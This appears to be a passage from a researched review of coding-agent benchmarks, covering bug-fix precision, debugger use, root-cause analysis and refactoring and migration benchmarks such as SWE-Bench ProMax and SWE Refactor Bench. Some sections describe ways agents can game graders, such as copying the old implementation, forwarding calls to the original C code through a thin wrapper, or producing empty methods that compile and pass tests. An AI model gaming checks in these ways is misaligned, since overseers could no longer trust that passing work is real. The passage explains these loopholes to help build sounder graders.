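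They also scored three models on 40 programs from DebugBench. GPT-5.1-Codex again had the lowest precision, 61.9%, and the highest pass rate, 90.0%, though it passed only one more program than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result suggests that the pattern does not depend on PDB's own method of inserting faults, but like the other check, it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for real faults.

*SWE-Synth* (2025) did include real bugs from GitHub in a similar test, and 11 participants were right 55.17% of the time. But its bugs come from a different method than PDB's, and a bug can look natural and still be unusually easy. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs agents insert on purpose, as the models in PDB do, are less varied and typically far simpler than real ones. Bugs that agents caused by accident while adding a feature were harder to fix.

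In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs that contained either an accidental bug from a language model or an artificial one, such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of the 504 accidental bugs and 9 of the 504 artificial ones. If software is similar, pass rates on artificial bugs overestimate how well models fix real ones. The effect on precision is harder to predict, because a real bug may need a larger repair and may also lead a model to rewrite more of the code around it.

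Zhu, Lim and Kan provide the most direct evidence on real faults. They tested two Qwen models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs that people made in Java projects. Before the models were trained to make small edits, their successful repairs had an average excess distance of about 0.11, so surplus editing isn't limited to artificial faults. But these small models repaired only 7.4% and 14.9% of the bugs, and nobody has published the same measurement for the leading models.

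## Finding the faulty line, with and without a debugger

A repair score doesn't show whether a model found the fault. A model can pass the tests by rewriting the code without locating the fault, or it may find the faulty line and still write a bad patch. Researchers can measure fault localization separately to tell these cases apart. Localization is also useful by itself, because a developer who knows the faulty line can write the correction without the model.

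### What a debugger shows

An interactive debugger runs a program under a developer's control. The developer sets breakpoints, which are lines where the program must pause. During a pause, the developer can inspect variables or step, which means running the next line and pausing again. Python's debugger is called pdb. Suppose a developer uses it on the original invoice function, with a member's order of exactly 100 euros:

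```
(Pdb) b 5
(Pdb) c
(Pdb) p total
10000
(Pdb) p total > 10000
False
```

The command `b 5` sets a breakpoint on line 5, `c` runs the program up to it, and `p` prints a value. The total is correct, so the fault is not in the loop above. The comparison is false for an order that should get the discount, so the fault is in the comparison.

Researchers expected models to need a debugger because a failed test usually shows only the final result. A model that reads the code has to work out the intermediate values itself, and earlier models were bad at this. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier models correctly predicted 46 to 81% of the outputs of Python functions with 3 to 13 lines. Recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, correctly predict 93 to 98%.

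Microsoft's *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss et al., 2025) gives agents the Python debugger pdb, along with tools for viewing and editing files and running the tests. In one example, a program crashes because a downloaded table has no column named "Price". The agent pauses the program at the failing line, prints the column names and finds one called "prix". It could not have learned this from the code, because the name appears only in the downloaded data.

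They tested the agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and let them read the tests. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| o1-preview | 10.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| o3-mini | 8.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 |

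With the debugger, GPT-4o scored slightly lower, though within the variation between runs, and the three stronger models scored higher. Part of the gain for o1-preview and o3-mini may have come simply because having a debugger led them to investigate before editing. Without it, both mostly edited code without exploring the project, and a run ended after ten edits.

A later experiment in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from adding pdb to a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that could already run any command. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified went from 55.0% to 55.8%, while the average cost per task rose from $1.02 to $1.62. The agent gave up on 53% of its debugging attempts. On one Astropy bug, it went through 29 debugger interactions without clear progress, because each command requires a new call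 to the model and reveals only a little of the program's state.

The agents in debug-gym could run their own code only through pdb, so their gains may come partly from being able to run code at all. Xiang and colleagues' agent could do that from the start.

Stepping line by line also works better for people than for models. Xiang and colleagues built a debugger that returns the record of a whole function call, including its inputs, the lines executed, variable changes and the result. With this tool, the same agent resolved 63.8% of the tasks at $1.28 each.

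### 610 faults and three levels of access

Localization is hard to score on real projects because a bug can have several reasonable fixes in different places. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, 55.0% of the basic agent's patches passed the tests, but only 47.0% covered the lines that the reference patch changes. Daxerer and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a single known fault into each program and asking only for its location.

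The 610 faulty programs are versions of 144 correct Python solutions to LeetCode problems, each with one expression changed on one line. Most are under 20 lines long. In a program that calculates the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later, for example, the fault replaces a minus sign with a plus. Other faults shift a number by one, swap `and` with `or`, use the wrong variable, or return a constant. Every fault makes at least one test fail.

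Daxerer and colleagues then rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that preserve its behaviour. They shortened variable names to single letters, split up expressions, restructured loops and conditions, added useless code and misleading comments, or combined many such changes. They checked that each rewritten program failed the same test assertion as before and passed every test once they restored the original expression, and they kept 3,022 programs.

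The three agents used GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent received the problem description and the faulty program, but not the tests. The prompt said that the program contained one injected bug and asked for the most likely line. There were three levels of access to tools:

- With no tools, the agent could only read.
- With optional tools, it could run its own Python scripts, with or without a debugger.
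- With encouraged tools, it had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence from the running program before deciding.

Each agent attempted every program twice at every level, for a total of 65,376 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent found the fault:

| Model | Programs | No tools | Optional | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Original | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
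| GPT-6 Luna | Rewritten | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Original | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Rewritten | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Original | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Rewritten | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

The agents found nearly every fault just by reading. In an audit of 195 correct answers, all but three explanations described the inserted fault, so the agents rarely reached the right line by luck. This fits the Precise Debugging Benchmark's finding that models often edit too much even after finding the fault.

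On the rewritten programs, encouraging tool use removed 63% of Luna's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen's, but this was only 21 and 13 more faults found per 1,000 runs. Luna used 27.0 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and Qwen 14.7 times as many. Costs rose only by factors of 5.0 and 3.4, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. Each additional fault found cost about 6 cents with Luna and $1.40 with Qwen. Sol used 18.4 times as many tokens and gained nothing. Without tools, it was already faster and more accurate than the other two were with them.

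### What the rewritten programs show about memorization

The LeetCode solutions come from a public dataset intended for training code models. A model that has memorized a correct solution could find the fault by comparing that solution with the faulty one, without understanding the program. If the agents depended on memorized solutions, changing the text should have made them much less accurate.

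Renaming variables to single letters left only 40% of the original four-token sequences intact, and adding useless code and comments made a typical program five times as long. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy.

Accuracy fell mainly when the rewriting restructured loops and conditions. On these programs, Luna lost 2.1 percentage points and Qwen lost 2.4. On programs that combined many changes, Luna lost 3.8 and Qwen lost 2.1. In about 70% of the new errors, the agent blamed a condition with a double negation, such as `not (not total > 10000)`, although such conditions make up less than 8% of the lines. Some of the inserted faults consist of an extra or missing `not`, so an agent looking for one bug can easily mistake a harmless double negation for it. Running the program shows that the condition works, which probably explains why tools helped most on these programs.

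The experiment is good evidence that the agents don't need to recognise the exact text of a solution. It doesn't rule out that they already know the problem. The descriptions stayed the same, and a model that remembers the usual algorithm can apply it to either version.

Daxerer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewriting the code made models miss 78% of the faults they had previously located. Its programs averaged 250 lines and most of its models dated from March 2025, so longer code and weaker models could both explain the difference. A lower score on rewritten code does not prove memorization, since the new syntax can also confuse models.

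### Running the program instead of stepping through it

When the tools were optional, the agents rarely used the debugger. On the rewritten programs, Sol used it in 0.2% of runs, Luna in 0.3% and Qwen in 6.2%. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a short script instead, usually one that called the program with a few chosen inputs. Luna used no tool at all in 88% of its runs.

The models still got most of the benefit when tools were optional. Luna gained 1.5 points with optional tools, using 3,300 tokens per run, and 2.1 points with encouraged ones, using 55,000. Qwen gained 1.3 points either way and used about half as many tokens when tools were optional. For short programs like these, it therefore makes sense to offer tools without insisting that models use them.

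The debugger's own contribution is unclear, because every agent that could run scripts also had access to the debugger. The tools also don't explain all of the improvement. In a rough breakdown, nearly half of Luna's gain with optional tools came from runs where it used none.

Being able to run code can help weaker models more than stronger ones. In an earlier experiment by Daxerer on 16 deliberately obscured LeetCode programs, optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

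All of these programs are unusually easy to diagnose by reading. They fit on a screen and come with a precise description of what they should do, and in the main experiment the agent was told that there was exactly one fault. A developer who hears that a member didn't get a discount has much less information. The cause could be in another file or in the customer's data, or the shop may have changed its rules without announcing it.

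### Finding the cause in a running system

Larger systems can fail even when every line of the application code is correct. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested Luna and Sol on 90 failures in microservice systems, where an application consists of many small programs, or services, that call each other over a network. The agent had to name the component that caused each failure. It received the time period, a list of components and between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of recorded data per case. The data included measurements such as memory use and, in most cases, logs or records of calls between services.

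In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, Luna's first answer was right in 68.9% of cases and Sol's in 87.0%. Luna's error rate was 31%, compared with about 2% on the original LeetCode programs, and Sol's was 13%, compared with 0.1%. A larger number of possible answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher error rates. Guessing the answer in a typical case was about as hard as guessing among 29 components, and many of the rewritten LeetCode programs have more than 29 lines.

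The evidence is harder to interpret because errors can appear in a service that isn't at fault. In one case, a configuration fault left a shop's inventory service with no running copy to receive requests. Requests stopped reaching the service, so it reported no errors. The errors appeared in the cart service, which could no longer connect to it. Two agents designed specifically to diagnose such faults blamed the cart service.

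Codex with Luna found the real cause in seven commands. It wrote a script to compare every component before and during the failure, and noticed the cart's failed connections. It then read the logs from the minutes around when the failure began. The inventory service had answered requests until 01:59:22, and the cart's connections began to fail one second later.

Across three cheaper models, set-ups that left the investigation to the model averaged 65 to 77%, while specialised agents with partly fixed procedures averaged 16 to 53%. Bi and colleagues did not test any of those agents without its fixed steps, so the procedures may not be the only cause of the difference. Switching from Luna to Sol improved results far more than having either model reason for longer. It also made them more consistent. Luna's three runs with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while Sol's scored between 86.7% and 87.8%.

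Real incidents can be messier than these, since Bi and colleagues left out cases with several faults and cases where they found no evidence of the fault in the data. They also gave credit for identifying the right component regardless of the explanation.

Stricter scoring produces much lower results. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests agents on 59 incidents. An agent scores zero on an attempt if it misses any root cause, and it loses credit for naming components that did not cause the incident. The top model on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 56.2%.

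A correct answer is also weaker evidence of understanding in these systems than in the LeetCode programs. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures after reconstructing how each fault spread. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but linked it to the visible symptom through a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. They identified the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an analysis of 5,000 agent runs, also reports that agents with the right answer often missed links between the affected services.

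## SWE-Bench ProMax: refactoring across many files

A developer looking for a fault can start from a symptom, such as a failed test, but refactoring offers none because the program already works. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE Refactor Bench* that agents can cheat by copying the old implementation, since it also passes every test of behaviour. A grader therefore also needs evidence that the new structure exists.

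One solution is a test that uses the new structure. In the invoice program, the developer moved the discount rule into a function called `member_discount`. A test that calls `member_discount(10000)` and checks that it returns 1000 fails on the old program, which has no such function, and passes on the new one. But the test requires that exact name, so it is unfair unless the task description gives the name. The test also passes if the agent adds the function but leaves the old copies of the rule in place.

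SWE-Bench ProMax uses only tests to score refactorings. Shi and colleagues took its tasks from real commits in which developers changed the tests along with the program, so the updated tests can refer to the new structure. Experts then checked that each task description states what the tests require.

### From 29,782 commits to 170 tasks

Shi and colleagues searched GitHub projects with at least 500 stars, written mainly in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ or Rust. They looked for commits made after January 2025 with "refactor" but not "bug fix" in the message. They started with 29,782 candidates, tried to build a working environment for each, and dropped those whose reference patch failed the tests.

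Experts, assisted by language models, reviewed the rest and removed tasks that involved a single file, few lines or a very simple pattern. They also deleted tests that enforced implementation details or checked behaviour outside the refactoring. Because a commit message such as "refactor auth module" gives an agent almost no information, they wrote a new description for every task, specifying which components should change, how, and what behaviour must stay the same.

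This review targets the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't guarantee that the tasks are sound. SWE-Bench Pro also had rewritten descriptions and reviewed tests, and OpenAI still judged about 30% of its public tasks to be broken. No one appears to have audited ProMax independently. Shi and colleagues also don't describe trying the tests on deliberately incomplete refactorings, as Pigott did with lazy patches in ExpertCrowd-SWE.

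The final 170 tasks come from 70 projects. On average, their reference patches change 11.5 source files and 261.6 lines, plus 4.5 test files. A few very large tasks raise these averages, but 70% of all tasks involve ten files or fewer.

Many of the tasks involve more than refactoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Shi and colleagues used to label the tasks, marked 43.5% as also adding a feature and 41.2% as also fixing a bug. One task is to let PlantUML, a program that draws diagrams from text, schedule Gantt charts by the hour instead of by the day. This changes what users see, so an agent could fail by getting the new feature wrong. ProMax is better described as a benchmark of large maintenance changes, most of which include refactoring.

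### The F Prime task

The largest task comes from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. F Prime is written in C++, where files share definitions through header files, which they name in `#include` lines. One F Prime header, `FpConfig.hpp`, had come to hold basic number types, platform settings, constants and build switches. Changing one setting there forced developers to recompile nearly the whole framework and the projects that depend on it.

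The developers created a new header, `FPrimeBasicTypes.hpp`, and moved the framework over to it. Their patch changes 244 files, including drivers, operating-system code, services and tests, but it adds only 591 lines and removes 514, an average of fewer than five changed lines per file. Most of the edits are small, and the difficulty is in finding every place that needs one.

The patch also changes the templates that F Prime's code generators use to produce C++ files. An agent that searched only the C++ files would miss these templates, and the generators could keep producing code that uses the old header.

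The F Prime task has a large effect on the benchmark's statistics. The C++ tasks change 21.4 files on average, counting tests, but only about 11 without it.

### What the scaffold changes

Shi and colleagues tested six models in two scaffolds, the minimal mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, which has more elaborate tools for editing files and running commands. Each attempt could use up to 300 steps and $10.

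| Model | Resolved, mini-swe-agent | Resolved, OpenHands | Cost per task, mini-swe-agent | Cost per task, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% | $0.19 | $3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% | $2.32 | $4.77 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% | $0.10 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% | $0.93 | $0.78 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% | $0.37 | $0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% | $0.60 | $1.49 |

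GPT-5.2 resolved 37 tasks in mini-swe-agent and 70 in OpenHands, which moved it from fifth place to first. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in OpenHands and fell to last. GPT-5.2 resolved only four more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight more than GLM-5 in OpenHands, so chance could explain the order of these three.

Both of GPT-5.2's scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Someone who saw only the first would greatly underestimate what the model can do, and a better scaffold might raise the second.

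Part of the difference may come from the number of steps taken. GPT-5.2 averaged 25 steps per task in mini-swe-agent and 115 in OpenHands. The reference patches change about 16 files, including tests, so 25 steps leave little room to read, edit and check everything, and the model may have stopped too early. But GLM-5 took about 110 steps in both scaffolds and still gained almost 14 percentage points, so additional steps can't explain the whole difference.

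A scaffold can also change the gap between two models' scores. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 13.1 points higher than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano in a scaffold with only a command line, but 2.6 points higher in Codex. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, notes that giving every model the same prompt makes a comparison fair but doesn't measure the quality of each model's own scaffold.

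Scaffolds built for bug fixing can be a particular problem for refactoring. Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *RefactorBench* that several open-source agents had built-in prompts and examples written for resolving GitHub issues. When asked to rename something, many of the agents first tried to write a script to reproduce a bug. The researchers rewrote the prompts before measuring performance, so their scores don't reflect this problem.

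Another obstacle, harder to remove, was that some scaffolds reject any edit that introduces an error. This helps with bug fixing, but it interferes when an agent renames a function, because the program is broken until the agent has updated every call.

### Newer models

The six models tested on ProMax are no longer the newest, and no later scores appear to be public. Shi and colleagues contrast the 41.2% on ProMax with scores above 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI now lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on Verified, using mini-SWE-agent. Current models would therefore probably do better on ProMax too, but contamination makes it hard to estimate by how much.

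The refactoring part of SWE Atlas tested somewhat newer models, and the best completed fewer than half of the tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues report that these tasks require about twice as many changed lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro. ExpertCrowd-SWE is even more recent but covers large changes of all kinds. On 80 of its 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs, so even the newest models don't complete large changes reliably.

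### The places agents miss

According to Shi and colleagues, agents on ProMax fail mainly because they don't finish the refactoring. They often find and edit the central files, then stop before making the same change in outlying callers, configuration files, documentation and test data.

SWE-Bench ProMax compares how many files Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and the original developers changed. The numbers are similar for patches of up to about five files, but for larger patches the agents change fewer files than the developers. About 90% of the developers' patches involve 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the agents' patches involve ten or fewer.

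One task uses Betaflight, software that controls drones. Its `motorPwmProtocol` field stored the protocol for every type of motor, although PWM is only one of the protocols. The reference patch corrects this and other misleading names, and changes 62 files. If an agent renames the field but misses one file that uses the old name, that file no longer compiles, and the agent gets no credit for its other edits.

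A smaller patch may still be complete, since an agent may have found a design that needs fewer changes. Very large patches can't explain all the failures. Only 30% of the tasks involve more than ten files, and GPT-5.2 failed 58.8% of all tasks in its better scaffold. Even if it failed all of those larger tasks, about half of its failures would be on tasks with ten files or fewer.

Agents can also miss files that they have been told to edit. RefactorBench has 100 handmade tasks in nine Python projects, with three versions of the instructions for each task. The most detailed version lists every file that needs editing. With these instructions, GPT-4 solved only 27% of the tasks, and in about 44% of the checks for a required change, the agent had not edited the relevant file. A human developer solved 87% with shorter instructions and a limit of five minutes per task.

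Gautam and colleagues suspected that the agent was losing track of its work because the scaffold showed it only the results of its five most recent actions. When they added a summary of all its edits so far, it solved 43.9% more tasks on average. The paper is inconsistent about whether the improved agent used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a change of model may account for some of the gain.

Working longer doesn't necessarily help. On ProMax, failed attempts took many more rounds than successful ones. Some agents repeatedly made an edit and undid it when tests failed, without reaching any new files.

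### How much of the difficulty is size

ProMax's tasks generally involve both refactoring and making a large change, so the benchmark can't separate the difficulty of the two. Its results by language suggest that patch length is not the main factor. The C tasks have the longest patches, averaging 424 lines, yet the six models resolved an average of 62% of them in OpenHands. They resolved an average of only 24% of the TypeScript tasks, which have the shortest patches, averaging 123 lines. This comparison is rough because 25 of the 28 TypeScript tasks come from one project, Angular.

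Other benchmarks contain much smaller and much larger refactorings. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) contains changes to individual methods in 18 Java projects and excludes commits that also changed behaviour. For *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest refactorings they could find in six languages. The sizes below are averages for the reference patches.

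| Benchmark | Tasks | Files changed | Lines changed | Check for the new structure | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | 1,099 | 1.1 | 52 | A program that recognises refactorings | Yes |
| RefactorBench | 100 | 4.3 | 68 | Tests that inspect the code without running it | No |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | 11.5 | 262 | Tests updated by the original developers | Yes |
| CodeTaste | 100 | 91.5 | 2,605 | Rules about patterns in the code | Yes |

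SWE-Refactor shows that even small refactorings can be difficult. It gives the model a method to change and an operation to perform, such as extracting part of a long method into a new one. The model's answer must compile, pass the project's tests and contain the requested refactoring. The last check is necessary because one set-up produced empty methods that compiled and passed the tests.

On a sample of 200 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex completed 82.6% of those with a single operation but only 39.4% of those with two, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. The second figure is imprecise because only 33 tasks had two operations. In most failures, the model performed only part of the refactoring or restructured the code differently, though a different restructuring may sometimes be just as good. Agents can therefore leave a refactoring incomplete even when it involves one or two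 files.

The scaffold had a large effect here as well. The much weaker GPT-4o mini completed 23% of the extract-and-move tasks alone and 81% when a second agent reviewed its work. Language models can therefore exceed GPT-5.1-Codex's low score on these tasks.

RefactorBench has more direct evidence that size matters. No agent in the main experiments solved a task that required changes in more than six files. Gautam and colleagues also combined tasks that the agent had solved separately into groups of three, and it solved none of the combinations. Some of these failures would have happened even if size had no effect, because an agent that usually solves each of three tasks will still often fail at least one. The models are also old, and newer ones can handle far larger changes.

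In one version of the CodeTaste benchmark, the agent receives a detailed description of the refactoring. Its patch scores zero if more tests fail than before. Otherwise, the score is the share of rules the patch satisfies. Each rule requires a pattern to appear in the code or to disappear from it.

GPT-5.2 averaged 69.6%, although the typical task is several times as large as one in ProMax. Its edits were also about as focused as the developers' own, without the surplus edits that OpenAI models made in the Precise Debugging Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 32.1%. It often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project without checking each match, and kept the tests passing in 43% of tasks, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2.

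The 69.6% on CodeTaste is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 41.2% on ProMax, because CodeTaste gives partial credit and used a different scaffold. But it does show that the model can handle a change to a dozen files. Larger changes seem harder mainly because each additional place to edit is another chance to miss something, while combining different kinds of change is difficult even in a small patch. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same refactoring in programs with five, 50 and 500 callers.

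### Deciding what to refactor

In all these tasks, someone else has already decided what the new structure should be. A developer who maintains a program also has to notice which parts need restructuring. The second version of CodeTaste tests this by giving the agent only a general area to improve, described in an average of 38 characters.

The best score, again from GPT-5.2, fell to 7.9%. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 7.7%. Both are average scores that include partial matches, so they are not the percentage of cases in which the agent made the same choice as the developers.

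Asking GPT-5.2 to write a plan before it changed anything raised its score to 15.1%. The score reached 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the developers' solution picked the plan closest to it. Without a plan, agents tended to make changes that were too small. Some fixed a misspelled class name and ignored the wider problem. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. The equivalent in F Prime would be keeping the old header and having it forward to the new one.

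These scores are weak evidence of poor judgment. The benchmark rewards agreement with one team's decision, and another refactoring might improve the program just as much. A second group of developers given so little guidance might not match the first either, but Thillen and colleagues did not include a human comparison. The leaderboard on LogicStar's *CodeTaste* page still lists only the original five models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones choose differently. A blind review by the projects' maintainers, like the one METR organised for bug fixes, would better show whether the agents' own choices are worth merging.

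## SWE Refactor Bench: moving a whole repository to another technology

Hong and colleagues built SWE Refactor Bench to score migrations that replace a project's technology, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. When a developer refactors within one technology, tests can call the new functions, and those tests fail on the old program. After a migration, other programs should be able to call the library exactly as before, so there are no new functions for a test to call.

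### Why the unchanged program passes every test

Call the original repository A and the one that the agent hands back B. A migration has to meet two conditions:

- **The old technology is gone.** B no longer relies on the old language, framework, platform or build tool.
- **Observable behaviour is equal.** B(x) = A(x) for every input x that the task covers.

A behavioural test checks that the agent's version of a program produces the same result as the original on one input. An agent that changes nothing will therefore pass. Adding tests can expose more faulty rewrites, but never an unchanged program, because a test that the original fails would require a change in behaviour. SWE-bench avoids this problem because the unrepaired program fails at least one test in every task.

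Neither condition implies the other. The unchanged program behaves correctly but still uses the old technology. A Rust program that returns zero for every call no longer uses C but behaves wrongly. An agent can also write a thin layer of Rust that forwards each call to the old C code. This version passes every behavioural test, so a grader has to look at the code to detect it.

### Twenty migrations, three stages

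The benchmark has 20 tasks based on real open-source projects. Seven change the programming language, for example from C to Rust. Seven change the framework, for example from Flask to Starlette, both used to build websites in Python. Three move a program to another platform, and three replace the build tools that compile and package a program, for example Maven with Gradle in a Java project. The projects range from 803 to 358,006 lines of code.

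The agent receives the full requirements but none of the tests, and has between six and 30 hours, depending on the task. It has no internet access, and the project's history is reduced to a single commit so that it can't look up how the developers handled an earlier migration. The evaluation then has three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the submitted code and answers between five and ten questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. The submission has to meet every criterion.
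2. **Behavioural tests.** A script runs fixed checks recorded from the original program. There are 130,118 of them across the 20 tasks, and a submission has to pass all those for its task.
3. **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents each spend an hour looking for a difference in behaviour that the fixed checks missed. To reject a submission, an agent has to supply a counterexample, a test that runs successfully on the original program and fails on the migrated one.

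The score for one submission is

score = M × T × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

M is 1 if the submission passes the audit, and T is 1 if it passes every fixed check; each is 0 otherwise. The number of verifiers that find no counterexample is s. If four of the six find none, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8. Hong and colleagues count a submission as accepted only if all six find none, which gives a score of 1. If all six find a counterexample, the submission still scores 0.4.

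### What happened in 520 runs

Hong and colleagues tested eight models, several of them at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. Each of the 26 resulting configurations attempted every task once.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and some fixed checks | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed some fixed checks | 252 |
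| Passed both, but a verifier found a counterexample | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

On the fixed checks alone, 118 runs would have received full marks, but 90 of them were wrong by the benchmark's standard. The average share of checks passed is also a poor guide to the ranking. Kimi K3 had the highest share, 93.9%, but scored only 19.5 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 passed 92.8% and had the best score, 47.0.

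Opus 5's score of 47.0 makes it look more dependable than it was. Five of its 20 submissions were accepted, earning 25 points, and the other 22 points came from six submissions in which verifiers had found a fault. The score is also the best from five effort settings. Opus 5 scored 31.0 at the highest effort setting and averaged 32.3 across all five. With one attempt per task, a single task can move a score by five points, so part of the difference between settings could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 28.5. Hong and colleagues did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

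The results differed widely by type of migration:

| Type | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |

Changing build tools leaves most of the program's own code unchanged, which probably explains why agents passed the fixed checks more often. Verifiers then broke 28 of the 34 submissions that reached them. Changing languages replaces nearly all the code, and only 12 of 182 runs reached the verifiers.

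*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of moving whole projects, found that the average share of tests passed fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000. In SWE Refactor Bench, nine of the 28 accepted submissions come from the smallest project, an 803-line upload server, but ten come from two projects with more than 75,000 lines each. One of these two changes build tools and the other changes platform. The amount of code that has to change is probably a better measure of difficulty than the size of the project.

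No agent produced an accepted solution for 13 of the 20 tasks. Some of these could be impossible as specified, because the tasks have no reference solutions. Hong and colleagues instead check that the original program passes all its own tests. This confirms that the tests describe the original correctly, but not that anyone can reproduce all that behaviour with the new technology.

In *SCARFBENCH*, Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation for their own tasks. Experts wrote each of 34 business applications in three Java frameworks, and each application's test suite had to accept all three versions. Agents then had to complete 204 tasks, each moving an application from one framework to another. Every task had a known solution, yet only one migration by any of the five agents passed its full test suite. The agents used older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4,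 so current ones would probably do better.

### Counterexamples outside the fixed checks

The verifiers found differences that the people who wrote the checks had not thought of. One task moves ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, from one Go web framework to another. The server decides how to handle an upload by reading the file type in the request. The original cuts this text off at the first space or semicolon, while one migrated version cut it off only at a semicolon, so the two handled an upload differently if the request contained an extra space.

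Another task is to rewrite go-yaml, a library that reads configuration files. The original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a time, as in 21:59:43,10. A version in the language Zig read the same value as text, so a program that expects a time would receive text instead.

A counterexample is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion because anyone can run it on both programs, but it doesn't show how much the difference matters. Hong and colleagues limit the search by listing permitted and forbidden areas for each task. For example, verifiers can't reject a submission for a mistake the original also makes. Within the permitted areas, a difference on a rare input counts as much as one on a common input.

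The number of accepted submissions also depends on which models the verifiers use. Two of the six verifiers used Claude Opus 5 and found counterexamples in 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions they examined. The other four used weaker models and found them in 22 to 26%. Without the two Opus verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. Better verifiers would probably reject some of the 28 as well, so an accepted submission may still contain undetected differences.

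An agent can use the same method while it works by running the original program and comparing the results. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 63 machine-learning projects that agents had to move from the PyTorch framework to JAX. A procedure that repeatedly compared the new program with the old one raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.649 to 0.723 out of 1. In a different scaffold, an ordinary second round of editing made 22 of the 63 projects worse. With the comparison procedure, the second round made only two worse.

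### Should a near miss count as zero?

Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. Of all 520 runs, 18 failed exactly one check.

Four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks when they moved a website from the framework Vue to React. The original site sends visitors from `/` to `/#/`, but the new versions left the address unchanged. Hong and colleagues argue that this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. Five models passed 380 of 381 checks when they changed the build tools of PyCryptodome, a cryptography library. Their packages had an empty description, so the library's page in Python's public package directory would have been blank.

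Hong and colleagues count both as failures because the original did not have these faults and real users would notice them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also uses a strict score. It gives agents a finished program and its documentation, and they have to write source code that behaves the same way. Yang and colleagues point out that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

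A percentage also depends on how the author divides behaviour into tests. One per cent is about 217 checks for the Vue website and about one for GraphHopper, a route planner with 113 checks.

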